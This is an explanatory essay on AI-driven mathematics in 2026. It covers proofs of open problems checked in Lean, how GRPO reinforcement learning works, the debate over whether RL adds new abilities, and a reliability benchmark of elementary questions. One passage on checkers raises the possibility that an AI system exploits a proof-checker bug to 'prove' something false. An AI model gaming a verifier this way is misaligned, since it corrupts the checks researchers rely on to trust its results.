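Unlike olympiad problems, open problems have no known solutions. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a language model first resolved a somewhat famous open problem in May 2026. Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

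In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger result that needs no outside force.

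On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For newcomers, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recommends imagining that each number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x). Adding up these probabilities to a million predicts about 78,627 primes, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the two counts never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Here the gap is 129 and the square root is 1,000.

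Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Marcus concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have done it alone.

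Other results needed much less guidance. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, estimated that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, for a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Six OpenAI papers dated 4 December present a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026)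 cites a separate report that the proof checker Lean accepted the central theorem.

### One update of reinforcement learning

The models behind these results began with next-token training. Developers then added reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A common form of it is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek and elsewhere introduced in 2024. Suppose the problem is to count the two-digit prime numbers, of which there are 21. One update goes as follows:

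1. The model writes several complete attempts, say eight, by sampling from its own probabilities.
2. A program reads the final answers and gives a reward of 1 for 21 and 0 for anything else. Suppose two attempts are right.
3. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight A of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.
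4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to raise this sum:

A₁ × log P(attempt 1) + … + A₈ × log P(attempt 8)

As in next-token training, the log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. But here the model wrote the attempts itself, and they are weighted so that training makes the failed ones less likely. The full method also limits how much one update can change the model.

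Because the model continues from its own text, it can also learn to recover from mistakes. An attempt that goes wrong, backs up and still reaches 21 earns the full reward, so longer chains with more checking can become common without anyone writing examples of them. On a 1,000-step problem, a model that gets one step in a hundred wrong will almost never get every step right, but if it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, it succeeds 37% of the time.

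The method also teaches the model nothing when all eight attempts at a problem fail, because every weight is then zero. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups.

The reward can come from a proof checker instead of an answer key. The model then gets a reward only if its whole proof is valid, so it can no longer get one by guessing from small cases.

### Many attempts and a proof checker

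Running a model many times doesn't change its parameters, but it can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Someone still has to find a correct proof among hundreds of incorrect ones. Majority voting, which worked for single moves in the Tower of Hanoi, doesn't help when correct answers are rare.

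Lean does this job for mathematics. It is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results.

During training, Lean's verdict can serve as the reward, which changes what the model learns. After training, the same verdict only rejects bad proofs.

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But the natural numbers in Lean include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code, and for around 38 of those 290 theorems, the code doesn't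 state the paper's main result. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis got much closer scrutiny. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the theorem matches a statement experts had already vetted, that the code compiles, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

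Using several checkers matters because AI models found bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026. A system could in principle exploit such a bug to "prove" something false, but Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, has not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Aaronson noted on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction so far, while several without one had.

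Rubinstein's check covered 1,484,729 declarations, the definitions and lemmas that the theorems depend on. In unchecked work of that length, even very rare errors would compound. With a checker, an error leads to another attempt rather than an invalid proof.

### New ability or better odds?

Generating many proofs in parallel and checking them only helps if the model sometimes writes a correct one. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning enables a model to write proofs it couldn't write before or only makes it write its best proofs more often.

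*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning.

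An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves the easy problem on 30% of attempts and the hard one on 2%. After training, it solves the easy problem on 95% of attempts and never solves the hard one. The table gives the average pass@k over both problems, as a percentage.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 47.5 |
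| 10 | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 93.4 | 50.0 |

This loss is plausible because the model rarely earns a reward on the hard problem, while updates from the easy one change parameters the model uses for both.

Large values of k can make a base model look better at reasoning than it is. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing finds the right one within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming tasks, where lucky guesses rarely work.

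Researchers at Nvidia replied in 2025 with *ProRL*, in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on a wide range of tasks. They reported gains on some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it got. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that Yue's conclusion does not hold when training introduces problems in a planned order. Order could well matter, because a model learns nothing from problems it always fails. Practice on easier problems can raise its chance of solving harder ones until some attempts earn a reward, much as easier graphs helped models learn the path-finding task.

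The mathematics of 2026 is harder to use as evidence in this dispute. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have copied them, but a new proof can still combine known methods. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Outsiders also can't compare pass@k on such problems, because the companies have not released the base models.

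For long proofs, the distinction matters less than it seems. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will get the whole proof right about once in five billion attempts. If training raises the figure to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. Training has then put the proof within the model's reach, even though the model could already do each step.

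These results show that a system that generates text token by token can carry out a long inference. Lean alone can't explain the success, because the gold-medal models of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The results are still consistent with the narrower claim that next-token training by itself doesn't make long inferences dependable, because the successful systems all had further training, and the biggest results also relied on large searches, checkers or expert guidance.

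Marcus adds that Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics have no counterpart in fields such as medicine or business. This limits how far the results generalise, because the rewards and the filtering work best where a program can check the answer. Even in mathematics, a model that can prove a hard theorem may still get an easy question wrong.

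## Elementary questions asked repeatedly and in variants

A proof search can succeed even if hundreds of attempts fail, because a proof checker can identify one that works. Someone who asks a chatbot how many chairs are in a photograph usually asks once and has no checker, so they need a model that is right every time. The best models of 2026 still fall short of this on some very easy questions.

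Pass@k hides this weakness because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The stricter pass^k counts it only if all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is pᵏ.

If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, it has a 99.99% chance of being right at least once in four independent attempts (pass@4) and a 65.6% chance of being right all four times (pass^4). Adding attempts raises pass@k and lowers pass^k.

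### Sixteen right answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. The questions form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The test both varies and repeats its questions, whereas earlier tests usually did only one, as GSM-Symbolic did by varying them.

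The main score, family pass^4, counts a family of four questions only if the model answers each question correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers collected six answers to each question, without letting the models search the web or run code. The usual estimate of pass^4 from six answers is the share of the 15 possible sets of four that contain no mistake. One wrong answer leaves five such sets, so by this method a single mistake among a family's 24 answers cuts its score to a third.

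The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires sixteen correct answers. That average is still well above what independent errors would produce, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right 61.4% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass^4, compared with about 70% if its errors were independent.

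The models did better than this prediction because their errors cluster. Suppose a model never fails on 90 of 100 families and gives wrong answers 30% of the time on the other ten. Its accuracy on a single try is 97%, and it gets all sixteen answers right on about 90 families. A model with the same accuracy but with errors spread evenly across the families would get all sixteen right on only about 61. So the top models seem almost perfectly dependable on most of these families and have trouble with a few.

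Other models had much lower family scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%. With only 136 families, chance alone could shift Astra's score by four or five points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

Even the weakest model solved nearly every family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between this looser score and family pass^4 the family reliability gap, and it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A large gap is weak evidence that a model has an ability but uses it inconsistently if the looser score is easy to get by guessing. If one right answer out of sixteen is enough, someone guessing among four options would succeed 99% of the time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a similar pair of measures on school mathematics and factual questions,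 and treats a right answer to any one variation as a rough upper limit on what the model knows. When a question has few plausible answers, that limit can be far above what the model knows.

### Questions chosen because a model failed

These figures don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues started from embarrassing model mistakes that people posted on social media, worked out which skills those mistakes involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A question also had to be easy to explain and easy for people without special knowledge, and a failure had to look absurd. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

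This filter can raise a model's measured error rate. Suppose there were 1,000 questions before filtering, and a new model answered incorrectly 1% of the time, always on the same 300 questions. If the filter kept only those 300, the model's error rate on the test would be about 3.3%. The real effect could be larger or smaller, depending on how many easy questions the filter removed.

The filter also lets in some questions that models usually answer correctly, because one error was enough to include a question, even if it came from Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Five models tried each question four times, for a total of twenty attempts. If every model were right 99% of the time, 18% of such questions would still get at least one wrong answer.

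Comparisons between companies might be slightly unfair for the same reason. Only one of the five models came from OpenAI. Newer models tend to share some weaknesses with the same company's older models, so the filter may have selected more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that measures reliability. A test that represents ordinary use may find fewer unknown faults, but it gives better evidence of how a system will perform for its users. By this standard, *Humanity's First Exam* is mainly a search for faults. It shows that the best models still have them, but does not measure how often a typical user will run into one.

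The researchers also had people answer the seed questions. At least three of four people answered each question in the final set correctly, and average accuracy was 90.8%, according to Faisal. The best models were therefore more accurate on a single try, but the comparison is inexact because the models also answered the variants. A person with 90.8% accuracy and independent errors would get all sixteen answers right only 21% of the time. People's errors surely cluster too, but it would be wrong to assume they would get a perfect score.

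The human errors also raise a doubt about the answer key. When one person in ten disagrees with the key on an elementary question, the reason is usually carelessness, I think, but sometimes the question may be ambiguous. A few ambiguous questions would matter a great deal for models that are wrong only 2% to 4% of the time. Five would be less than 1% of the total but could spoil nearly 4% of the families.

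### Misread pictures

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those "in the forefront" have no steam (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order (green, yellow, white, blue, blue).

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of the wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. Of the 544 questions, 316 came with an image and 228 were text only. The image questions made up 58% of the total but produced at least 73% of the errors, so their error rate was at least about twice that of the text questions.

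If a top model's errors divide in the same way, and it is wrong 3% of the time overall, it would get at most about 2% of the text questions wrong, which is a very good record on questions selected for difficulty. The best models' errors could divide differently, though, because weaker models make most of the mistakes.

A model can misread a picture and still reason correctly from what it sees. If it mistakenly sees five mugs without steam and answers "five", its inference is sound. But errors of perception and reasoning can be hard to separate. To answer the question about the neon sign, a model has to read the words, find the third letter of each, identify its colour and keep the answers in order. It could see every letter correctly and still lose track of the order. Miscounting is also ambiguous, because a model can overlook an object or count one twice. For the neon sign, giving the model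 a written list of the letters and their colours would show which kind of error it made. If it then answered correctly every time, the errors came from misreading the picture.

Kelly and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned before answering, and found that extra reasoning helped far more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. This makes sense if the visual errors occur when the model takes in the image, since further reasoning would start from the same mistaken premise. On text, the improvement suggests that the models often had a working method but carried it out badly when they answered quickly. Writing out steps similarly removed most of the difficulty with multiplication and the star graphs.

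Some of the text questions closely resemble the tests that first suggested models follow statistics instead of rules. Eight families of questions ask the model to manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning, as the shift cipher did. Another 13 contain strict instructions that go against what the model would naturally write. Other kinds of reasoning get little coverage. Only two families test cause and effect, so one bad family would halve a model's score on that skill.

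### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

The best-known elementary question on which language models failed uses only text: "Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?"

Alice's brother has seven sisters, because Alice is also his sister. In general, if Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1, however many brothers there are. The tempting answer is six, the number next to the word "sisters" in the question.

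*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina et al., 2024) used this question to argue that the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could not be trusted with basic reasoning, despite their high scores on standard tests. The researchers also gave the models control problems similar in form, and used the results to rule out that the models had simply misread the sentences or the numbers.

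Most of the other innocent explanations for a failure don't fit either. The solution takes one short step beyond reading the text, so errors have little chance to build up, and it needs hardly any computation. The answer key is right, assuming there are no half-sisters. The most likely cause is therefore a learned shortcut. In most texts that give a number of sisters and then ask for one, copying the number or adding it to another probably works, and nothing in that habit would lead a model to count Alice herself. However, the experiment did not vary the models' training, so this is an explanation by elimination.

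One short problem is too little evidence for the "complete reasoning breakdown" in the paper's subtitle. A habit tied to a particular phrasing can cause a model to fail on one kind of question without affecting its answers to others. Leading models of 2024 also solved most school word problems, including versions with new names and numbers.

The original question is now a poor test of newer models. The question and its answer have been public and much discussed since 2024, so a 2026 model could get it right from memory. A fair test would need new relationships as well as new numbers. Kelly and colleagues tried to avoid memorization by keeping 432 of their 544 questions private.

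### Random slips and brittle answers

Suppose two models each answer a family of four questions four times, and each gives 12 right answers out of 16.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Model B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Both models are right 75% of the time, and both fail the family. Model A can do the task in every form but makes occasional slips, so asking it each question several times and taking the most common answer would remove most of its errors. Model B is brittle and fails whenever the question takes one particular form, so its most common answer to that form would still be wrong.

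A family score alone cannot distinguish these models. Kelly and colleagues also apply pass^4 to single questions, and by that measure Model A fails all four questions while Model B fails only one. But brittleness on a question with an image may only mean that one picture was harder to read than the others. The clearest evidence of faulty logic would be a text question a model always gets wrong, alongside a variant it always gets right.

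Slips like Model A's arise partly because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. This randomness causes mistakes only where the model is unsure. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 99.9999%, it could answer the question thousands of times without a mistake. Removing the randomness makes the answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since the model then repeats the same answer whether or not it is right. DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles when it always chose its most probable token.

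Inconsistency matters more when a model acts as an agent and has to get many steps right. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every agent model it tested. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on open-ended tasks. The agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but varied the order. Some of that variation is harmless, because many tasks can be done in more than one order.

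Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions can fail most tasks with many steps. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would complete fewer than half of its 23-step tasks. But the errors on *Humanity's First Exam* were far from independent. An agent whose work avoids its weak spots could run much longer than 23 steps without a mistake, while one that has to count objects in a photograph at every step might fail almost immediately.
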